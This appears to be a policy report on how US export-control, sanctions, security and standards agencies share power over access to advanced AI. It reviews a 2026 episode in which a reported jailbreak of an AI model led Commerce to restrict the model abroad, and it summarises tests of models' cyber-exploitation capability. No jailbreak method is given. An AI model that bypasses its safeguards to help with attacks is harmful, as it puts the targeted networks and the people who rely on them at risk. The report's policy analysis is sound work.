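# Coordinating export control, sanctions, security and standards agencies over access to advanced AI

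## The controls on AI access and the agencies that hold them

Controls on AI access are the rules by which a government decides who may obtain advanced artificial intelligence, and in what form. Most of them come from older law. Governments have long licensed exports of goods with both civil and military uses, frozen the assets of foreign adversaries, defended their own networks and published technical standards. The United States has applied these powers to AI one after another, starting with export limits on advanced chips in October 2022. In June 2026 it used export powers to block foreigners' access to a finished model. The law firm HSF Kramer says this was the first time export controls restricted foreign access to a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

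Congress did not write any of the statutes behind these controls with advanced AI models in mind. The powers remain with the agencies that received them for earlier purposes, and which agency can act depends on what a foreign buyer is trying to get.

### Four forms of access

The most tangible form of AI access is the chip. Training and running large models takes thousands of specialised processors, most of which Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes. Customs officers can seize chips at the border, but the US government will have trouble recovering them once they reach a warehouse abroad.

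A company can also rent computing power over the internet from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and many smaller firms, which run data centres full of chips. A firm in Shenzhen can train its own model on chips in Malaysia without bringing any into China.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored as a very large file, and anyone who has the file can run the model, alter it and strip out its safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private. Other developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish theirs for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the weights once they have spread across the internet.

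Most people use AI models remotely. The developer, or a cloud company acting for it, runs the model and sends back answers through an app or a programming interface. The provider can close an account in seconds.

Officials tend to use "remote access" for both renting computing power and using a model remotely, but the two give customers different degrees of control. A customer that rents computing power can bring its own model and use it as it likes, while a customer that uses a developer's model receives only its outputs, subject to the developer's safeguards.

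### Export control: BIS

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civil and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets BIS control the export of goods, software and technology, their re-export from one foreign country to another, and their transfer within a foreign country. Under the "foreign direct product rule", BIS also claims jurisdiction over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment, which is how it controls a chip from a TSMC plant in Taiwan.

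The basic instrument is the licence, a permission for a specified transaction. An exporter applies to BIS, and the departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application and object. (Defense has also been called the Department of War since September 2025, and the documents below use that name.) The list of destinations that require a licence changes often. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send such chips to a Malaysian company's data centre in Malaysia, but might not need one if the company building the data centre there has its headquarters in the United States.

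BIS can also restrict exports to particular foreign companies, institutes and people by naming them on the Entity List. Controlled exports to them then need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, a Beijing AI developer. Commerce has considered using the list against Chinese AI models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The list is an odd tool for that purpose because it directly affects only exports to a listed party. Listing a Chinese developer would reduce its supplies of American technology, but would not by itself forbid an American to download the developer's model.

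BIS can act faster and less publicly by sending an is-informed letter instead of publishing a rule. In the letter, BIS tells one company that certain of its exports now need a licence. Nvidia received one in 2025 about products it was selling to China, and HSF Kramer observes that BIS is using these letters more and more.

When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the regulations treat the release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. For example, if a chip design company in California gives an Iranian engineer on a work visa access to controlled design files, it has exported them to Iran. Permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic similarly covered foreign nationals as such, including the company's own employees, as the law firm Spencer Fane points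 out.

These controls apply only when something is exported, and renting out a computer moves no item across a border. BIS advised in 2009 that selling computing capacity to a foreign customer was not an export of the computer. The November 2026 rule therefore regulates the chips instead of the rental. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Switching chips already abroad to that use can also require a licence.

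The rule sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, summed over one data centre or several linked ones. A chip's score is roughly its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The new control does not cover smaller rentals. Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This is more a threat to restrict their next shipment than a power over the chips they already own. Morrison Foerster call the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

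The control list, by contrast, no longer names model weights. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of certain models as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and the November 2026 rule deleted the category. BIS could still try to control one company's unpublished weights by sending it a letter, since weights closely resemble software or technology. It cannot control published weights, because the regulations exempt software and technology that anyone can freely obtain.

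Remote use of a model is the hardest case to fit under export controls. A chatbot user receives an answer, not the model's weights, so it is far from clear that anything on the control list has been transferred. In June 2026, Commerce acted on the view that it had. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has sued over the resulting loss of access.

### Sanctions: OFAC

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers sanctions, most of them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Under that act, the president first declares a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. OFAC can then freeze the American assets of the foreign parties behind the threat and forbid Americans to deal with them. Adding a party to the blocked list is called a sanctions designation. In January 2025, for example, OFAC designated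 Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing cybersecurity company, for its part in hacking American infrastructure. American banks had to freeze any assets they held for the company, and American firms could no longer sell it anything, including chatbot subscriptions.

Sanctions cover services and money as well as goods, so OFAC can act even when no item is transferred. A company that is only on the Entity List can still open a bank account in New York and, on the traditional reading of the export rules, pay to use an American model, but a company that OFAC has designated can do neither. OFAC therefore has the clearest legal power in the American system over remote use and rented computing power, but only against parties it has already identified or against places under near-total embargo, such as Iran and North Korea.

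Outside those cases, sanctions are a poor way to control access to AI. No existing sanctions programme is based on how capable a model is, and a list of blocked parties does little to stop a customer who hides behind a shell company. The 1977 act also exempts "informational materials" from the president's powers. Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they stopped the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. It is unclear whether the exemption protects published model weights or a model's answers.

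### Security: NSA, the Pentagon and CISA

The security agencies know the most about what a dangerous model could do, and they have the least power to stop anyone selling one.

The National Security Agency (NSA), a part of the Pentagon, collects signals intelligence and protects classified and military networks. Its authority comes from national security statutes and presidential directives. It can set binding security requirements for those networks, but it cannot tell a private developer whom to serve.

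The Pentagon exerts control through its purchasing. Under procurement law, it can designate a supplier as a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defence work, as it did to Anthropic in 2026 after the company tried to limit military use of its models. The designation can hurt a company badly, but it covers only what the government and its contractors buy, so a bank in Frankfurt can keep using the product.

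The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, got its present form from a 2018 statute. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies about their own systems, but it mostly advises hospitals, utilities and software companies. CISA lost about a third of its staff in the year to mid-2026, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices.

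### Standards: NIST and CAISI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), like BIS, is part of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 to oversee weights and measures, and in AI it publishes voluntary guidance for companies. NIST includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has the government's main civilian team for testing AI models. CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration restructured it and dropped "safety" from its name (Fortune, 2026). Since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

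CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with the big developers, concentrating on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It can't compel a company to hand over a model or delay one. It doesn't yet have its own statute, but a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

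### What the president assigned in June 2026

President Trump signed two documents in the first week of June 2026 that divided up the government's AI security work. He signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. On 5 June he signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the military and intelligence agencies.

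| Agency | Executive Order 14409 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities; co-leads the cyber benchmark and the voluntary review framework | Helps coordinate a joint AI security strategy |
| NSA | Co-leads the benchmark and framework; its director decides which models are "covered frontier models" | Helps willing companies protect their models; co-writes the security strategy and test methods |
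| CISA / Homeland Security | Co-leads the benchmark and framework; directs civilian agencies' cyber defence | Homeland Security helps coordinate the security strategy |
| Pentagon | Hardens its own systems | Speeds up buying of frontier models; revises its rules on autonomous weapons |
| Director of National Intelligence | No task | Leads collection and analysis on foreign AI |
| Energy | No task | Applies AI to national security missions; helps companies protect their models |
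| State | No task | Writes a strategy for working with allies on threats from foreign AI |
| Commerce, through NIST | The lead agencies must consult it on the benchmark and framework | No task; not an addressee |
| Commerce, through BIS | No task | No task |

The order centres on a framework for covered frontier models, which are those whose measured cyber capability calls for government review. Developers may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order, none of this may be read as a mandatory licensing scheme.

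The order is about hacking, so it gave the lead roles to agencies that defend networks and banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as framing AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector. Treasury has a role because it protects the financial system. Neither document mentions sanctions or export controls. Leaving out BIS made some sense, since the order dealt with which models are dangerous and how to patch software before attackers use them, and had little to do with foreign customers.

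But both documents also contain the usual clause preserving every agency's statutory authority, so BIS lost none of its powers, even though it had no part in the plan. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement, Commerce imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. Export controls were the only power that anyone used to force a model offline.

### What has changed since

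Congress has not transferred any of these legal powers since June, but who directs their use has changed considerably, in ways that don't follow the June assignments.

The Commerce Department has regained a role. It now houses the voluntary reviews, which have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. It is hard to tell how this fits with the lead roles in the order, because the administration finished the framework in August but has not released it. The framework was still unpublished when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders could not establish, including which models it covers. The government also exerts some control without a legal order. In late June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government asked it to. The Center for American Progress'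 *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this as licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The think tank firmly opposes this administration, but OpenAI itself announced the government's request.

CAISI has grown closer to the White House. The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there to report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on reporting by The Information. By November, CAISI officials had been told to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). At that point the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

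Trump has placed a "Super Intelligence Force", which he announced on 4 October, above all of these agencies. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). It has 120 days to finish its work. Scott Kupor, one of its leaders, told Curi that it may recommend that different agencies each regulate a part of AI, so the June assignments may change before the end of winter.

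BIS's press release for the November rule on data centres, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's in-house staff for security policy. Treasury has no power to issue export regulations, and the June order gave the National Security Council no assignment. Yet by the bureau's own account, these two bodies wrote a major export control and BIS supplied the legal authority. The statutes alone would not show who decided on AI access in this case.

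The statutes still determine what the government can lawfully order, whoever writes the order. The table shows the agencies' powers over each of the four forms of access as of early December 2026.

| Form of access | Export control (BIS) | Sanctions (OFAC) | Security (NSA, Pentagon, CISA) | Standards (NIST, CAISI) | Overlap or gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Strong: licences by product, destination, use and buyer | Bars sales to designated parties and embargoed countries | Pentagon reviews licence applications | No power | Overlap: BIS and OFAC can restrict the same buyer under different rules |
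| Rented computing power | Indirect: licences the chips, above a size threshold | Bars service to designated parties and embargoed countries | Advice and help to willing data centres | No power | Gap: no licence for the rental itself; smaller rentals escape the new rule |
| Model weights | No control category since November 2026; a letter to one company is possible; published weights are exempt | Bars transfers to designated parties; effect on published weights unclear | NSA helps willing developers prevent theft | Tests by agreement | Gap: no general rule for unpublished weights, and almost no reach over published ones |
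| Remote use of a model | Commerce used it in June 2026; legal basis in dispute | Clear power, but only over designated parties and embargoed countries | NSA decides which models are "covered"; Pentagon can keep a supplier out of defence work | Tests before release, by agreement | Overlap: several agencies have a hand in one release. Gap: no statute settles which of them decides on foreign access |

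## Why one agency cannot run all the controls

The simplest cure for this scatter of powers would be to pick one agency and hand it everything. The case against doing so rests on four premises:

1. The legal powers come from different statutes, and one agency cannot borrow another's.
2. The knowledge needed to use them is spread among model testers, intelligence agencies, financial investigators and trade officials.
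3. The missions conflict, sometimes inside a single department.
4. A buyer whom one agency turns away can often get much the same thing through a market that another agency supervises.

All four are plausible, but they aren't equally strong. The best test so far came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department tried to control a frontier model under its own powers and signature.

### Eighteen days in June

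Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

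Amazon researchers then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told senior officials about it on the Thursday evening, according to Keeping Pace News' *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the NSA had verified the jailbreak, according to a Politico report relayed in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026).

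At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and had about 90 minutes to comply. Until further notice, the company would need a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign national anywhere, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

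Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, but he gave no technical details. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, recounts a fuller explanation from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, the jailbreak gave users something close to a working cyber weapon, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and the company refused.

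Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon had got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

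Officials still have a decent case for acting first. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls a fast, sweeping suspension the conservative move, since it stops the possible export before officials argue about the technical merits. A wrongful suspension costs money and damages goodwill, but nobody can take back an attack tool once a foreign service has used it.

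The suspension affected more people than its terms covered. Anthropic could not reliably tell in real time which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Inspectors can trace a shipment of chips by serial number, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out, but an ordinary login doesn't show a user's nationality. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

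On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's staff talked with officials almost daily. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and legal authority (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed restricted. So the model with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than any safeguard.

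On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls, citing BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during routine coding. The company had also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls but set no criteria for doing so, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

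### Is using a model an export?

Commerce had to fit a concern about a chatbot's hacking ability into export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports that pose an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

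Both legal grounds for the June requirement are strained. The military-intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the requirement covered every foreign person in the world, including civilians in countries such as Norway. Mayer Brown accept that the risk of diversion had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but say that no one had ever used these grounds for so broad a licence requirement. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never before used the emerging-technology power at all. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they say section 4817 requires.

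The bigger difficulty is whether remote use counts as an "export". BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and they were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 BIS rule, under which a "release" of technology has to reveal something about it, so potential access doesn't count. Fable 5's users never see its weights, architecture or source code.

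One possible reply from Commerce is that access does leak the technology if distillation works. In distillation, a rival puts an enormous number of questions to a model and trains its own on the answers. But engineers can also reverse-engineer a program from its object code, the machine-readable form that a computer runs, and the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should matter for model access but not for object code.

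Commerce could also argue that some of the models' answers are controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers answers that would help someone mount a cyberattack. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any controlled item that their answers would help build. The weights would have been easiest to control, but controlling them alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including some of the people needed to fix the flaw.

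Rozenshtein calls the government's legal authority plausible. The case against that authority looks stronger for remote use, but Commerce withdrew the controls before any court had ruled on a customer's challenge.

Treasury could not easily have stepped in, because OFAC has no equivalent of the is-informed letter and its statute exempts informational materials, although its Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud services. Commerce cannot simply adopt Treasury's broader reading, because that reading rests on a different act of Congress. The Harvard essay describes the result as a "checkerboard of authority" in which no single regime squarely supports what the government did. Current law therefore supports the premise about separate statutes.

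### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress can change the law and has started to. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS control remote access under ECRA. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The U.S. Senate's narrower *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) has sponsors from both parties.

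| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| By what route | Any network connection | Rented computing infrastructure only |
| To what | Any item under ECRA | Only items on BIS's published control list |
| Level of risk | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
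| Expiry | None | After ten years |

The House text would probably have supported the June letter, if a model counts as an "item". Its wording could even cover a foreign engineer in California using a server in Virginia. The Senate text would not have supported the letter, because it doesn't cover ordinary use of a model or most foreigners. In its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the think tank IAPS wants the Senate to add managed platforms on which customers train models. It also warns Congress to set careful limits if it includes finished software as well.

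When the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, its sponsor, Mike Lawler, said that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items" (Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House*, 2026). Five months later, Commerce acted as if those controls did apply. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS needed new authority. The bill suggests this but doesn't prove it, since Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power that an agency already has.

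As of summer 2026, only the House had passed the bill. It went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins, and IAPS was still pressing the committee for changes after the June letter. BIS then based its November rule on data centres on the chips, which suggests that it still had no separate power over remote access.

Enactment would weaken the argument from separate statutes, but BIS would still need other agencies to tell it which models are dangerous.

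### Who knew what

Commerce signed the June letter, but much of the knowledge behind it came from outside the department. Amazon found the flaw, and the NSA reportedly confirmed it. In July a House committee asked the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, whether his bureau had done its own analysis. Kessler answered that CAISI, another part of Commerce, handles assessments, according to S&P Global (2026).

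Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, Commerce's own testers thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the letter. Both views can be right, because strong safeguards can still have a hole in them. How serious the hole is depends on how much it lets through and who is likely to use it. Model testers can measure what gets through, while intelligence agencies are better placed to know which foreign services are looking for such a tool.

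The procedure didn't require anyone to put those answers together. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler testified that is-informed letters don't need their sign-off and that this one had no interagency review. The phone calls from Bessent and Cairncross show that other parts of the government were involved, but informally, which is a poor way to weigh evidence.

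BIS could hire its own model testers, and CAISI already sits in the same department, so the case against a single agency is weaker for testing than it looks. The case is stronger for intelligence, because what the NSA knows about foreign military hackers depends on its own collection, which no licensing office is going to duplicate. Financial knowledge seems to have mattered little in June, but it would matter more when someone has to trace the owners of a shell company.

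### Missions that conflict

Part of the Commerce Department's job is to help American companies sell abroad, but it also restricts those sales through BIS. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 because it "would have stifled American innovation". Thirteen months later, the department cut off every foreign user of two American models. Kessler still told Congress in July that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security. His bureau was then asking to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, although it had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. That was the longest gap since 2008, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies finding cited by S&P Global.

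This is the weakest of the four premises. Giving two agencies one aim each doesn't remove the conflict between those aims, and a single minister who has to weigh sales against security may at least weigh them. But a second agency can speak up for an interest that the first one forgets. In June that interest was cyber defence. People were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in important software, and the letter cut off their access for two weeks. Lutnick granted an exemption on the fifteenth day, but an agency responsible for defending networks might have asked for one on the first.

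A second agency's signature might also have eased suspicions about the motive for the export controls. The Pentagon had already fallen out with Anthropic over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. A second signature would have offered only modest protection, though, because every department involved answers to the same president.

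### Ways round a control

BIS did not license rentals of computing power, and OFAC could bar only designated customers, so Chinese companies could still get computing power even if both agencies enforced their rules perfectly. IAPS cites reports suggesting that China could rent the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100s, which would raise its total access to advanced computing power by about 60%. The November rule on data centres only partly closes this route.

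Controls on models also leak. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with the weights to follow for anyone to download. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results of joint tests by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. One test used 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious kind of success was running code of the model's choosing on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best closed models did it on about 20 of the 41. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had turned off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capability.

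By those figures, American developers still had something worth withholding in July. But Anthropic's evidence suggests that what Amazon got out of Fable 5 was not worth withholding, because Moonshot's older Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters that it was still an open question how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models in the American market.

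The premise about evasion therefore holds for rented chips, where BIS and Treasury can each address part of the problem. It applies much less to published weights, because no arrangement of American agencies can recall them.

### Who answers for the decision

The most serious objection to dividing the work among agencies is that none of them can be held accountable. If four agencies share a decision, it is unclear whom the company should persuade or whom Congress should blame. The events of June give this objection some support. One of the House members' twelve questions was who in the administration would decide whether access could be restored. Bessent, Cairncross and the NSA were all reportedly involved, and none of them signed anything public. When lawmakers asked Kessler about the analysis, he pointed to another office.

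But that other office was in Kessler's own department. On paper, the June decision was also about as concentrated as possible, with one department, one signature and no formal review by anyone else. Accountability was still poor because Commerce had published no criteria, disclosed no record of who assessed what, and set out no path to getting the controls lifted, all of which a single agency can omit as easily as five can.

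The objection does show that one named official has to make the decision and answer for it, however many agencies supply the evidence, but not that those agencies should merge. Even the broadest merger proposed, which would combine the export control and sanctions offices, would leave out CAISI and the NSA. The new agency's head would still have to ask CAISI what a model can do and the NSA who is trying to get it.

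## Writing definitions that every agency uses

An official who gathers evidence from CAISI, the NSA and Treasury needs all three to describe the same product and the same customer, but under current American law they often wouldn't. BIS opens a file on an item, OFAC opens one on a person, and the June executive order uses a category of model that neither agency's statute mentions.

The agencies now share a name for the technology. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule on data centres, uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order. The agencies have found it harder to agree on who counts as foreign or what it means to own a company.

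Agencies can work with different legal tests. There are good reasons for sanctions law to reach further than export law, and only Congress can rewrite either statute. But agencies need a common record that lists the same facts under the same names, so that OFAC can apply its own test to a BIS file without repeating the investigation.

### The terms that have to match

| Term | Export control (BIS) | Sanctions (OFAC) | Another definition in use |
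|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled item | Goods, software or technology under the export regulations | None needed: the ban covers nearly all dealings with a blocked party | Executive Order 14409: a model with enough measured cyber capability |
| Access or release | Revealing controlled technology or source code | Providing a service of almost any kind | House bill: using an item over a network connection |
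| Foreign person | Anyone except citizens, permanent residents and certain refugees; companies organised abroad | Starts from the "US person", which includes anyone physically in the United States | Senate bill: governments, companies and people of four countries |
| Ownership and control | Entity List: the listed party alone, for now. Data-centre rule: headquarters or ultimate parent | Blocked parties' combined ownership of 50% or more | China's registration rule: a change of owner or "actual controller" |
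| End use | What the buyer will do with the item | Usually irrelevant, since the party's identity is enough | China's draft: the kind of system the technology serves |

BIS treats an Iranian engineer on a work visa in California as a foreign person. OFAC treats the same engineer as a US person, because they are in the United States, and they must personally obey the sanctions on Iran. Each rule makes sense for its own purpose. But if the two agencies share a database with a box marked "foreign person", BIS will tick it and OFAC won't, so whether a search for foreign users of a model finds the engineer will depend on which agency filled in the form.

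Dual nationals cause a similar problem. For deemed exports, BIS goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while the State Department's arms-export rules count every citizenship the person has ever held. An engineer who left Iran and became a Canadian citizen is therefore Canadian to BIS but Canadian and Iranian to State. A file that lists every citizenship and the person's present location lets each department apply its own rule.

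"Access" is harder to define, because the agencies disagree about whether a regulated event has occurred. Suppose a researcher in Kuala Lumpur asks a hosted American model to look for flaws in a program. This is not an export under BIS's advisory opinions, but it is one under the theory behind the June letter to Anthropic. OFAC would say that the company has provided a service, which matters only if the researcher is a blocked party or in an embargoed place.

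China's government has drawn this line in advance. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson told Xie and Huang (2026), in *Commerce Ministry Explains Its Revision of the Export Catalogue*, that the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, although a company that uses its own overseas cloud can get an automatic licence. Serving foreigners through an app, a website or a programming interface doesn't count. A Chinese developer can therefore tell whether it is exporting, which Anthropic couldn't tell on 12 June. But the rule doesn't cover the case that alarmed Washington, a hosted model that helps a foreign hacker.

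Defining end use is difficult because uses change. The November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks what a shopper or social media user sees next, but the same chips could be training a language model the following week. Morrison Foerster point out that such a change can require a new licence, even when the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale. That requirement can only be applied if somebody notices the change.

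The agencies also differ on how much a seller has to know to be liable. The data-centre rule applies to exporters with "knowledge" of the prohibited use, which in the export regulations includes awareness of a high probability. OFAC can impose civil penalties on a company that did not know it was violating sanctions. So a cloud provider that asked reasonable questions and got false answers may avoid liability under the BIS rule and still owe OFAC a penalty.

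China's draft controls treat end use in yet another way. According to Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is "China's AI Ban" About?* (2026), a state-media commentary, agent technology above a certain performance level moves from "restricted" to "prohibited" if it is specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work. Unlike an ordinary end-use control, this rule seems to depend more on what the technology was built to serve than on what a foreign buyer plans to do with it. An entry such as "end use: defence" should therefore make clear whose defence it means.

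### Compute, capability or rank

The item itself is the hardest term to define, because a model has no natural unit. Lawmakers have tried three main ways to identify the models that matter.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to define which model weights it controlled. It controlled unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS rescinded the rule without enforcing it, so nobody knows how the threshold would have worked.

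A big advantage of compute as a legal test is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters active for each token (a word or piece of a word) by the number of training tokens, then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters, all active, that trains on 40 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold.

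But compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold covers fewer dangerous models each year. A developer and an agency could also reach different totals for the same weights if the developer leaves out later fine-tuning, or the compute that an older model used to write training data for the new one, and the agency counts them.

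Even BIS's compute thresholds measure different things. The Diffusion Rule counted the total number of operations in a training run, while the November rule counts how many operations a data centre can perform per second. The November threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of their rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The November threshold may still make sense, because BIS also wants to stop Chinese companies from running advanced models, which takes far less computing power than training them. But an entry of "above the compute threshold" in a shared file would be useless unless it named the threshold.

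Executive Order 14409 uses measured capability instead, which is much closer to the harm that officials care about. It is also slower, because testers need a finished or nearly finished model, and a developer can't classify its own model while the benchmark is secret. The result also depends on whether testers leave the model's safeguards on. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same item with the safeguards off, but with them on, Fable 5 is a much less dangerous product until someone finds a jailbreak. A capability definition has to specify which condition applies, and the safest course is to record both results.

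On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The technologies cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The draft excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers.

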